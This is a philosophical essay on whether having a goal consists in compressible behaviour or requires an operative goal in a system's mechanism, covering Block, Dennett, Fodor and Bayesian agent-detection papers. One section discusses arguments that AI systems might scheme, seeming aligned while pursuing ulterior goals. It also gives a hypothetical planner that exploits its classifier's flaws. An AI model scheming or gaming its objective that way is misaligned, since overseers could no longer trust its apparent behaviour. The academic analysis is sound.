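At two bits per move, enough to encode one of four directions, the table takes about 165 terabytes, which existing storage can easily hold. "Take a shortest route to the cheese" describes both machines' moves equally well and saves the same enormous number of bits for each. But the table only lists a separate move for each arrangement, and nothing in it sets the cheese as the goal.

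It is less obvious that the table lacks the goal than that Block's machine lacks intelligence. People readily say that simple devices are trying to do something, and a defender of the constitutive claim could say that the table really does have the goal of reaching the cheese. But random entries would almost certainly not all point along shortest routes, so anyone who saw the table's behaviour could infer that something had worked out the routes. The record doesn't show whether this happened inside the machine or earlier, when someone built the machine. Compression here is therefore very strong evidence of goal-directed computation somewhere in the machine's history, and weaker evidence of an operative goal in the machine itself.

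### Peacocke's remotely controlled body

Byrne's *Interpretivism* discusses a 1983 thought experiment about beliefs and desires by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Peacocke imagined The Body, a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals, each specifying what a typical human would do given a certain history and current stimulation. The Body therefore behaves as a human would in any circumstances. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

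Byrne finds this verdict debatable. He argues that the distance to Mars should make no difference, because shrinking the computer and putting it inside The Body shouldn't change anyone's considered opinion of its mental life. If the distance doesn't matter, the case is close to Block's list controlling a body, so it adds little independent support for the fourth step.

Peacocke's case shows that anyone applying the compression test has to specify which system they are judging. The Body would do nothing without the computer, so the behaviour that compresses so well belongs to the two together. An observer who didn't know about the computer on Mars would wrongly attribute the goals to The Body alone.

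Byrne also describes a compromise. An ideal interpreter could learn certain internal facts, such as someone being a hollow shell under Martian control, and treat them as cancelling the attribution of beliefs and desires. Predictive success would then settle what a system wants unless one of these facts disqualified the system. Dennett doesn't accept this compromise because, on Byrne's reading, he thinks the interpreter never needs to look inside the subject's head.

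### A program that wants its queen out early

Dennett's most familiar example is an attribution that predicts well although nothing in the machine matches it. In a review of a book by Fodor, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the rival program's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program had many levels of explicit representation, but none contained anything like "I should get my queen out early".

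The chess example shows that an attribution can be good even if nothing in the program explicitly represents the attributed state, but it doesn't show that a system can have goals without any goal-like machinery, because the habit with the queen presumably came from the program's procedure for scoring positions. The remark is also about an opinion on how to win, and the code may well have represented the aim of winning much more directly.

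Dennett also points out that nearly everyone believes that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has ever had the thought. Earlier in the review, he illustrates the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that mental terms describe what people are disposed to do. He imagines a bank customer who thinks his statement records currency moving between labelled boxes. When he learns of an overdraft, the customer develops a theory of "anti-dollars". What happens in the bank can be explained mechanically, but no object in the vaults is the overdraft.

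Dennett rejects the fourth step for systems that behave alike. He imagines researchers who discover all of Mary's psychological processes and build a robot, Ruth, whose processes match them. They then give another robot, Sally, a program that is equivalent to Ruth's but computes differently. Dennett says whatever Mary believes, Ruth and Sally believe too, because attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally predicts her actions just as well. Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, but he thinks attributions of belief aren't supposed to predict those.

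This is easy to accept if Sally merely reasons in another way. If she runs on a lookup table like Block's, it is the very point the two sides dispute. Dennett's own condition about exploding search would exclude her if it applied to belief as well as intelligence. He does think that structure matters indirectly, because a state's content depends on what the state does in the system, and only some structures can perform those functions; a brain "as homogeneous as jelly" could not think.

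### Fodor's demand and a second way to print bars

Fodor required much more than Block did. On his view, to believe or want something is to stand in a computational relation to an inner sentence, written in a "language of thought". According to Dennett's *Real Patterns*, Fodor would count the pattern that people see in one another's behaviour as real only if the same pattern also appeared, with less noise, among structures in the brain. Behaviour would then resemble the bar-code frames, which a program made by printing perfect bars and adding errors.

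In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz objects that Fodor's theory allows a person's beliefs and desires to change radically in "secret". The objection has force if the inner sentences change while everything the person is disposed to do stays the same. But the perfect actor example suggests that some hidden differences are acceptable, since most people would agree that wanting cheese differs from wanting to seem to want it.

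It is reasonable to ask, in support of Fodor's demand, why the behaviour looks so orderly if no orderly process lies behind it. Dennett answers by printing bars in almost the opposite way, starting with a blurred frame in which black dots cluster around the centres of five bars and thin out on either side. A program then repeatedly picks three vertically adjacent dots at random and gives all three the majority colour. After many repetitions the bars have fairly sharp edges, although no step in the process specifies where an edge should be.

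Dennett admits one could distinguish the results. The original program nearly always puts edges at exactly 10, 20, 30 and so on, whereas the slit leaves more of them a dot out of place. He thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and call both patterns bar code. But counting bits may favour the more detailed description. A bar-code frame has 80 edges between black and white along its ten rows. If a fifth of them are one dot out, equally often on either side, identifying the 16 wrong dots takes about 116 bits for someone who expects errors anywhere in the frame, but about 74 for someone who expects them only at the edges. Over a few frames, the saving would exceed the extra bits needed to state that errors fall at the edges.

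Compression can therefore detect differences in mechanism when they affect the errors a system makes. Real systems that work differently seldom make all the same mistakes, so perfect lookalikes are rarer in practice than in thought experiments. But Dennett can't easily use this point, because he sets aside Sally's errors and delays as irrelevant to what she believes.

Dennett borrows a phrase from Elizabeth Anscombe to describe order that does not come from an orderly blueprint. She wrote that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would generally be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, and that it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". Dennett explains this order by selection. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them, and evolution or learning can similarly produce behaviour that follows a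 wise rule stated nowhere. He and Paul Churchland add that language sharpens the result, because the brain's states vary in many dimensions but speech has to express them in separate words, much as the slit turns greys into edges.

This is a good answer to Fodor, because it explains how behaviour could fit a goal without an inner sentence stating that goal, but it doesn't answer Block, who never required inner sentences. An operative goal needn't be a sentence either. A number that marks a location is enough if it causes the system's choices.

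### What one would have to change to change the goal

In a footnote, Dennett answers the objection that a goal cannot cause any behaviour if it is only a pattern in that behaviour. He says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind that selection maintains has discovered a causal power, "a difference in the world that makes a subsequent difference". His example is a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. The sign would produce the belief in a free lunch more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd it draws more predictably than changing its colour or typography. An explanation of the crowd should therefore cite the sign's meaning and the belief it produces.

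Dennett speaks of testing such powers by manipulating variables, which is the central idea of interventionist accounts of causation. On these accounts, one variable causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by some other route, would change the second. The sign passes this test, but predictive success, which is all that description length measures, would not have been enough to establish that. A barometer reading predicts storms, but turning the needle by hand doesn't cause one. Barometer readings aren't the selected patterns that Dennett has in mind, but they show why a causal claim needs evidence from manipulation.

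Moving the cheese redirects both the route-finder and the lookup table, so the cheese's position is a cause of both machines' moves. Showing either machine a false picture with the cheese in the corner also redirects it. This changes what the machine registers about the maze, which is more like changing a belief than a goal. Mini and colleagues' edits to the eleven channels in the maze network were also more like showing it a false picture of the cheese than giving it a new goal.

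One item in the route-finder specifies its destination. Changing that item from the cheese to the corner would change the route-finder's moves accordingly in every maze. The table has no such item. Changing one entry alters only one move in one arrangement, so making the corner the goal would require rewriting a large share of the 660 trillion entries.

A defender of the constitutive claim could say that rewriting the table is still an intervention on its goal, though a laborious one. But setting the goal this way is the same as setting all the moves, and an interventionist needs a cause to be distinct from its effect. Ryle accepted a similar consequence for dispositions. Block reports him as holding that a glass's brittleness is simply the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. The table's goal would likewise be a summary of its moves. The route-finder's goal causes its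 moves, so the two machines differ causally although they always behave alike, and Dennett's footnote doesn't remove this difference.

Many systems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the rival chess program brought its queen out early because it scored positions partly by counting the squares its pieces attacked, and a queen attacks the most. Reducing the weight on that count would stop this, but it would also change how the program used its rooks and bishops. Nothing in the program controls the queen habit alone. Having an operative goal may therefore be a matter of degree, depending on how small a change would redirect the behaviour and how much else that change would disturb.

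### Compressing the inside as well

In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) looks for a stronger form of realism that keeps the flexibility of Dennett's account. He worries that predictive economy, Dennett's combination of accuracy and brevity, may not distinguish two algorithms that turn the same inputs into the same outputs. More data could help. For instance, timing the algorithms might show that the route-finder takes longer in winding mazes while the table takes the same time in all of them. But Millhouse points out that Dennett gives no account of when data are rich enough to support conclusions about what exists.

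Dennett's view allows someone to apply the test to a record of the system's internal states. Millhouse grants this but notes that it changes the role of those states. A modeller posits internal states to explain a record that contains only behaviour, but if the record contains the states themselves, they are already established and compression can only reveal a pattern among them.

Millhouse's own criterion is based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short program can compute the interpretation. For the route-finder, such a program could read the current target and the candidate routes from memory. The table's memory contains no candidate routes, so a program that interpreted the table as comparing routes would have to generate them itself. This might add only a few thousand bits to the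 program, since route-finding doesn't take a very long one. But interpreting the machine as a table would need none of those bits, so the simpler interpretation is the one that mentions no goal.

Recording internal states also lets the test distinguish between the programs that always found cheese in the top right corner. If one program's memory stores the position of the cheese as its target and the other's stores the position of the corner, the test could assign them different goals before anyone moved the cheese. To that extent, the extension answers the objection that the test treats different mechanisms alike.

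The drawback is that the fitted goal and the operative goal can now differ within a single set of data. The perfect actor's movements fit the goal "reach the cheese", while its memory might show that it chooses whatever will make it seem to want cheese. Someone who uses the memory to decide between them has accepted that mechanism determines the goal, and is using compression to discover the mechanism. That may well be the best use of the compression test, but it gives up the claim that having a goal consists in the compression of behaviour. Block drew the same conclusion about Dennett's condition on exploding search.

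Weighing everything together also raises a practical problem. The maze network has 32,768 numbers at the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. At 16 bits each, recording them takes more than 500,000 bits for every step the mouse takes, while recording the move itself takes only a few. The shortest description of the combined record would be almost entirely about the numbers and might not include cheese at all. To find a goal in it, one would first have to choose which internal states to include, and that requires some view of which ones matter.

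### Goal realism about neural networks

A similar dispute concerns whether trained networks have goals over and above their behaviour. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a common counting argument for expecting AI systems to scheme, that is, to seem aligned with human interests while pursuing ulterior motives. As *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) summarises this form of argument, if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. On this argument, far more goals would lead a system to behave well in training as part of a scheme than would lead it to behave well for the reasons its developers wanted.

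Belrose and Pope mainly object that this treats the possibilities as equally likely. By the same reasoning, networks should memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which they generally don't. They also object to counting goals at all, because they think it presupposes goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental and a system's behaviour follows from them. On this view, a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, which is how the route-finder is built.

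Their alternative is goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people can choose whether to attribute a goal that compactly explains the resulting behaviour. Belrose and Pope count Dennett as an ally, but their wording leaves more to the interpreter than he does, since he thinks the pattern is there whether or not anyone chooses to describe it.

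One argument against goal realism is that training rarely produces goal slots. An engine that could serve any goal would have to retain a lot of information that is useless for its present one, so a specialised network can store less. That may be right, but it is a claim about mechanisms, and a goal realist could accept it and conclude that most networks have no operative goal.

Belrose and Pope then argue that even if a network had an inner objective, we would learn little from knowing this. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate $N$ plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, then chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The system is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it searches for plans that score well on an explicit objective. Yet with a very large $N$, Belrose and Pope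 expect it to exploit the classifier's flaws rather than cunningly pursue fewer lawsuits. For example, it might choose a plan to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

The system's behaviour depends heavily on $N$, the number of plans. If the language model writes an odd plan once in a million tries, that plan has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 plans but is almost certain to appear among a billion. The inner objective is the same in both cases, but the goal that best fits the system's behaviour could change from careful surgery to avoiding surgery. This is good evidence that one can't predict a system from its inner objective alone. But someone who had fitted a goal to its behaviour at $N = 1{,}000$ would also mispredict what it does at a billion. Predicting the constant cleaning requires knowing about the language model, the classifier and the number of plans,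 so the example makes the mechanism more important to prediction, even though it makes the inner objective less important.

Belrose and Pope also use Fodor's frog example. In the frog's natural surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so snapping at either gets it the same meals. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one the frog aims at, and he attacked the theory of natural selection partly because selection couldn't settle the question. Belrose and Pope reply, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, that the frog has no goal that precise. This is some reason not to rely on mechanism to settle every question about goals. If a single detector in the frog responds to flies and dots alike, examining it won't reveal which one the frog wants.

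In a footnote they defend putting behaviour first on more general grounds, arguing that a change in goals would have no practical consequences if it made no difference to behaviour in any possible scenario. They admit that this argument is not airtight, because someone could reduce goals directly to states of the brain. The route-finder and the table suggest a further problem, since the difference between them has no practical effect in ordinary use but matters to anyone who wants to repair or retrain the machine. The route-finder has a target to replace, while the table has 660 trillion entries. If "any possible scenario" includes opening the machine and altering its parts, behaviour does reveal the difference, but only because "behaviour" now includes the results of experiments on the mechanism.

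Most of the published replies to Belrose and Pope were about counting. In a comment on their essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting goals and weighing them by simplicity are equivalent. For example, a specification that begins "the goal is" and takes the rest from whatever is in memory is short and allows a huge number of goals. His example assumes that the system reads its goal from a particular place, so it is most convincing for systems built like the route-finder.

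Other readers objected that people can expect AI systems to pursue goals robustly without accepting any strong form of goal realism. Belrose explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback, aimed at people who still thought some version of the equal-likelihood reasoning could work for goals. Anyone who rejected that reasoning altogether could reject the counting argument whether or not they accepted goal realism.

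## A Bayesian comparison of agents with devices

A goal passes Dennett's test if it describes behaviour in fewer bits than the bit map, which makes the test easy to pass. "It wants to reach the ground" helps a little in predicting a falling stone's path, since it rules out upward paths, but Newton's laws predict the path far better without mentioning wants. A stricter test would compare the goal with a good description that mentions no goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) made this comparison between an agent model and a device model, using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, given only its behaviour.

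Half of this method already existed as a theory of how people infer goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people do this by reversing the process of planning. An observer considers each possible goal, works out how likely the observed moves would be for someone pursuing it fairly rationally, and multiplies that by how plausible the goal was beforehand. In their first experiment, sixteen people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Their ratings also reflected routes the dot hadn't taken, so if it went around a wall when a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to goal B, people thought B less likely. The model that best matched the ratings allowed the dot to change its goal, with a prior probability of 25% after each move.

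But Baker and colleagues had told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, so nobody had to decide whether a dot had a goal at all. Orseau and colleagues wanted to answer that question.

### Two mixtures and a posterior

Unlike a device model, an agent model states what the system is optimizing. The comparison between them has four steps:

1. Combine many device models into a mixture, a weighted average of their predictions. Call the probability that this mixture gives to the observed outputs $M_d$.
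2. For each possible goal, solve the planning problem to find the best actions in every situation. Assume that the agent takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Average over all error rates $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and then over the goals. Call the resulting probability of the observed outputs $M_g$.
3. Give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each.
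4. Apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Because probabilities convert into bits, "agent" comes out ahead exactly when the agent mixture encodes the record in fewer bits than the device mixture. The agent half is in fact the same code as before. For $T$ choices between two options, one of which is best, averaging over the error rate gives a record with $k$ errors the probability

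$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}$$

For the mouse that went towards the cheese in 95 of 100 choices, with 1,024 equally likely goals, this comes to 43 bits, the same as the two-part code.

The rival description is now a mixture of devices instead of a bit map. If the cheese had always been on the left, a mixture containing only "turn left" and "turn right" would need 1 bit to pick the rule and the same 33 bits for the exceptions, or 34 in all. The cheese goal would still beat the bit map by 57 bits, but it would lose to the device mixture by 9, making the odds about 500 to 1 against the mouse being an agent (unless other goals on the list also recommend turning left). If the cheese had been on the left half the time, neither rule would have helped and the goal would have won easily.

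### Six trajectories in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four fixed balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains rules with only two inputs, the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). That makes 24 combinations of inputs and $4^{24}$, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$, deterministic rules.

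The device mixture has to learn which rule applies. If a combination of inputs has come up $n$ times and the triangle has made a given move in $n_a$ of those cases, the mixture predicts that move with probability $(n_a+1)/(n+4)$. A consistent response therefore has probability 1/4 the first time, 2/5 the second and 1/2 the third.

The table gives the negative log likelihood of six trajectories under each mixture. This is a description length in nats (about 1.44 bits each), so lower is better. The odds follow from the difference between the two columns.

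| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Indirect route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

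For the straight route, for example, the difference is 6.85 nats, and $e^{6.85}$ is about 940.

Two of the posterior probabilities in the paper don't agree with these likelihoods. For the circling triangle, the difference is 19.47 nats, but the paper's posterior implies 19.40. The device column may contain a misprint. If the triangle looped around four open cells for its 25 steps, the device formula gives 18.08 rather than 18.01, and the posterior is right. For wall-following, the difference is 25.46 nats and the posterior implies 17.24, a gap too large for a similar misprint to explain. The triangle is classified as a device with either figure.

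The bit map, which uses no hypothesis, is a third point of comparison. It takes 1.39 nats to record one of four directions, or about 35 nats for the 25 circling steps. The device mixture halves that, while the agent mixture does slightly worse than the bit map because no balloon explains the circling. The 100 random moves take 138.6 nats with the bit map, fewer than with either mixture, so by Dennett's standard neither mixture captures a pattern. The posterior probability of "device" is still 92%, but it is calculated on the assumption that one of the two mixtures is right, so a high posterior doesn't show that the favored description is good.

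The posterior measures how strongly a record favours one kind of description, not how purposeful the behaviour is. The triangle that took the indirect route used 66 steps for a 36-step trip, yet its odds of being an agent are about a hundred times those of the triangle that went straight to its balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. A simple reactive rule also predicts the straight route fairly well, so the agent model has less of an advantage there. By contrast, MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how well a goal predicts a policy.

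The goal-switching result is the most revealing. The triangle first seems to head for one balloon, then turns away and goes to the green one. With a separate model for each balloon and no way to combine them, the agent mixture needs 92.14 nats, and the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of the device. Baker and colleagues had found that people readily infer changes of goal, so Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. For the same moves, the agent mixture then needed 30.30 nats, and the odds became 700 trillion to 1 in its favour. The result for the maze network that seems to switch between the cheese and the corner would presumably depend just as much on whether the agent model allows switching.

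The triangle had no mechanism of its own, because the experimenter supplied its moves, much as the computer on Mars moves The Body. The results show that the calculation agrees with how the researchers would classify six simple paths, but they can't show that a high posterior is reliable evidence of an operative goal. Testing that would require systems whose inner workings someone had checked.

### A thermostat and a Go program

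Before their experiment, Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. They classify the stone as a device because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

A thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally long and predict the same behaviour, so the odds between them should be near even. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't determine agency, partly because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. Even odds seem a reasonable response to that intuition, because if the two descriptions are equally good, someone who refuses to call the thermostat an agent isn't missing any predictions.

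The third example of Orseau and colleagues is a game-playing computer, the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move. The full program also searched through possible continuations, but the policy network plays well without search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that the network strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it is entirely reactive.

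This is the clearest case of the test ignoring mechanism. The policy network is built as a device in exactly the paper's sense, a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, but the test classifies it as an agent because the mapping takes so many bits to state. A lookup table of Go moves would be classified as an agent for the same reason, and more decisively, because it would be even longer. Someone who holds the constitutive claim can accept this. Someone who holds the evidence claim should be cautious, because the agent verdict reflects how long and untidy the mechanism is, and an untidy mechanism need not contain a goal. The network might have learned to represent something like winning, but one would have to look inside it to find out.

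The example also leaves out the large amount of computation needed to predict moves from the goal. An observer can use "it wants to win" to predict a move only by working out which moves lead to winning, and nobody can compute perfect play in Go. Someone who knew the rules but played badly would get little from the attribution. Orseau and colleagues didn't calculate a likelihood for AlphaGo, and they couldn't have done so with their method, because it starts by solving the planning problem.

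### What the agent model gets for free

The planning problem in the gridworld is easy, but the agent model is still given the solution without a penalty. It has the whole map, the triangle's exact position and the best moves from every cell, while the device model has only one cell and the last move. Part of the agent model's success in predicting the triangle's moves toward a balloon may therefore come from better information rather than from the goal.

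Adding a stronger device, a table that learns a separate move for each cell, shows how much the choice of rival matters. Suppose that the triangle makes the same 20-step trip 1,000 times, with a single best move at every step. For the 20,000 moves, the bit map needs about 27,700 nats and the agent mixture about 11. The table predicts poorly on the first trip but learns quickly, and needs about 380 in all. The goal therefore saves nearly 27,700 nats against the bit map but only about 370 against the table, so almost all the apparent evidence of a goal was evidence only of a habit. Moving the balloon would distinguish the agent from the table, just as moving the cheese distinguished the two maze programs.

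The gridworld devices are a small, hand-picked class, so the verdicts depend on the researchers' choices. An obvious remedy is to admit every device that a computer program can describe. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with Ray Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. The resulting mixture learns to predict any computable behaviour nearly as well as the right program would. Its total extra log loss is at most that program's length in bits, however long the behaviour continues.

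Unfortunately, the device mixture now includes the agents. A universal programming language can express a planner. Let $c$ be the number of bits needed to write down the planner, the model of errors and the map. For every goal that takes $\ell(u)$ bits to state, there is then a "device" program of about $\ell(u)+c$ bits that plans for that goal and makes exactly the same predictions as the agent model. It follows that

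$$M_d\;\ge\;2^{-c}M_g\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{record})}\;\le\;2^{c}$$

However long the record becomes, attributing a goal can never save more than $c$ bits.

In practice this ceiling could be very high. If the planner and the map took 2,000 bits, it would allow odds of about $10^{602}$ to 1, while the strongest result for "agent" in the gridworld corresponds to only 49 bits. The bound is more important for understanding where the saving comes from. A good goal saves bits on every move compared with the bit map, so the total saving has no limit, but compared with a universal device mixture it can save only the bits needed to write down the planner. It saves those only because they aren't counted in the agent model's length, and the advantage would disappear if they were counted for both models.

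The remaining difference between the two sides would be whether the shortest program for the behaviour contains a planner. This is worth knowing, because it would distinguish behaviour that calls for planning from behaviour that a few reactive rules can reproduce. But it is still a property of the description. The shortest program for the lookup table's moves in the 25-room mazes contains a planner, even though the table itself does not.

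### Charging for computing time

Another way to keep the planner out of the device mixture is to make slow programs expensive. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study priors of this kind, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced. Their own version gives a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

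so that each doubling of the running time costs one extra bit. A device program that plans for $10^{12}$ steps pays about 40 bits for the time on top of its length. The cost of imitating an agent is therefore no longer a fixed constant, and Orseau and colleagues note that this greatly weakens the argument from universal languages.

A speed prior also puts savings of bits and savings of calculation on one scale, which description length alone could not do. However, even a large saving of calculation is equivalent to few bits on this scale. Sparing an observer the $10^{18}$ cell updates in Dennett's Game of Life example would count as saving about 60 bits.

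However, applying the speed prior only to devices biases the comparison toward agents. It penalizes device programs for their computing time but doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so if any device can also be represented as an agent, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting a goal of $\ell(u)$ bits by $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. A 10-bit goal would then have a weight of $2^{-20}$ instead of $2^{-10}$.

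They offer this only as an example of a correction, and it doesn't fit the problem very well. The agent model's unfair advantage grows with the amount of planning, but the correction grows with the length of the goal. "Win at Go" is short and very hard to plan for, so it would keep nearly all of its advantage, while a long list of easy errands would lose a lot. The mismatch is plainer under Schmidhuber's original prior, which Filan and colleagues show weights programs by $2^{-2\ell}/t$, up to a constant factor. If the length penalty for devices is already doubled, doubling it for goals only makes the two penalties equal, and planning time is still not penalized. A more even-handed method would penalize the agent model for the time its planner takes.

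Neither prior is practical. Solomonoff's is uncomputable, and Filan and colleagues show that theirs can't be computed in polynomial time. Their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time. This is presumably why the experiment used small mixtures designed for the gridworld.

### Whose probability it is

Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability and subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". They suggest that a prior could also reflect an observer's background knowledge and computing power. That would explain the Go example, since a strong player already has something like a planner for Go and can easily use the attribution, which is useless to a beginner who has no such planner.

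Even in the gridworld, someone who began with a 0.1% probability that the triangle was an agent would raise it to just under 50% after watching the triangle go straight to a balloon. More evidence would eventually resolve a disagreement about starting probabilities, but not one about which agents and devices to include in the comparison. The goal-switching triangle was almost certainly a device under one set of agent models and almost certainly an agent under the other.

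This is a difficulty for the constitutive claim. If having a goal consists in winning this comparison, a system can have a goal relative to one observer and lack it relative to another, without either observer being mistaken. For Dennett, only the choice between patterns depended on the observer. The difficulty is less serious for the evidence claim, because people with different priors often disagree about how strong some evidence is, and this doesn't make the fact in question relative to them.

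Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that there is no natural level of detail at which to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or to stop being hungry, and each of these could be the goal in the model. The gridworld avoids this difficulty because the researchers listed four goals in advance.

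Their point about fit is correct, but a result isn't arbitrary just because it depends on a model. Once the mixtures and priors are fixed, everyone gets the same answer, and the mixture that is ahead has predicted the moves better so far. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold.

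The phrase "the probability that the system is an agent" is more misleading than the calculation behind it. It suggests that there are two kinds of system and that we are unsure which kind we have. But the triangle's path to the balloon can be described in terms of an agent or a device, and neither description is false.

### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, deliberately take a different route. They describe "Agents and Devices" as a way to compare how well Dennett's stances predict, and propose to check instead whether a system's internal workings are consistent with its being a rational agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent acts for reward without being able to see the full state of the world. On their definition, a machine counts as an agent, relative to a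 particular POMDP, if three conditions hold:

- Some mapping assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world.
- Whenever the machine receives an input, its new internal state maps to the belief that Bayes' rule would give.
- The machine's output is always the best action given its current belief.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose that the number is 0, so the machine is "certain" of state 2 and outputs action 1. In the POMDP, the hidden state then becomes 1 or 2 with equal probability. The machine next receives input 1, which has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives

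$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35}=\frac14$$

and the formula that drives the machine does move the number from 0 to 0.25. The machine's number keeps matching the right belief in this way at every step, which is a strong constraint on what happens inside it.

The beliefs may still be false, because Biehl and Virgo require only that they be consistent with one another. A machine can therefore count as an agent while modelling a world quite unlike the one it is in. But they don't allow approximation, so the interpretation fails if the machine makes one wrong turn or one slightly inaccurate update. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 95 times out of 100 would not qualify as a cheese-seeker, although "Agents and Devices" handles this case without difficulty.

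Biehl and Virgo's definition is based on internal states, but it doesn't separate the route-finder from the lookup table, at least if the table's machine holds the current arrangement of the maze in memory while it finds the right entry. That memory then maps to a correct belief about the maze, and the machine's move is the best one. The definition requires internal states that can be interpreted as beliefs, but it doesn't require an operative goal inside the machine. Biehl and Virgo state that the goal need not exist anywhere in the physical system, since it is only part of the interpretation.

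Any deterministic machine also has an empty interpretation that qualifies, in which the hidden state of the world is a copy of the machine's own internal state and the reward is 1 whenever the machine outputs what it does output. The beliefs then update correctly and every action is optimal. This is the bottle cap's objective with beliefs added, and excluding it requires some preference for simpler interpretations.

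The definition also assumes that someone knows the machine's inner dynamics completely, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. We can read every weight in a trained network without knowing what the weights mean. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, which seems too strong. A network's weights fully determine what it computes, so if the networks behaved differently on the two tasks, the information was in the weights and the classifiers failed to extract it.

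### Every deterministic policy is optimal for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, again consider only behaviour, but they assume that the observer knows a system's entire policy and not just one trajectory. They ask which combinations of beliefs and goal would make that policy optimal, where the goal is always to achieve some kind of success at least once. Simon McGregor also worked on "Agents and Devices", which the newer paper partly challenges.

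The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every deterministic policy is the uniquely optimal policy for some combination of beliefs and goal. For example, if a system believes that its first departure from the policy would destroy all chance of success, its only optimal choice is to follow the policy. A policy that involves chance is never uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would be optimal whenever the mixture is.

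Every deterministic system behaves optimally for some goal, so if agents are defined this way, no special feature of their behaviour distinguishes them from other deterministic systems. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say that the Bayesian approach would have to overcome it. They present agent and device descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour rather than competing hypotheses.

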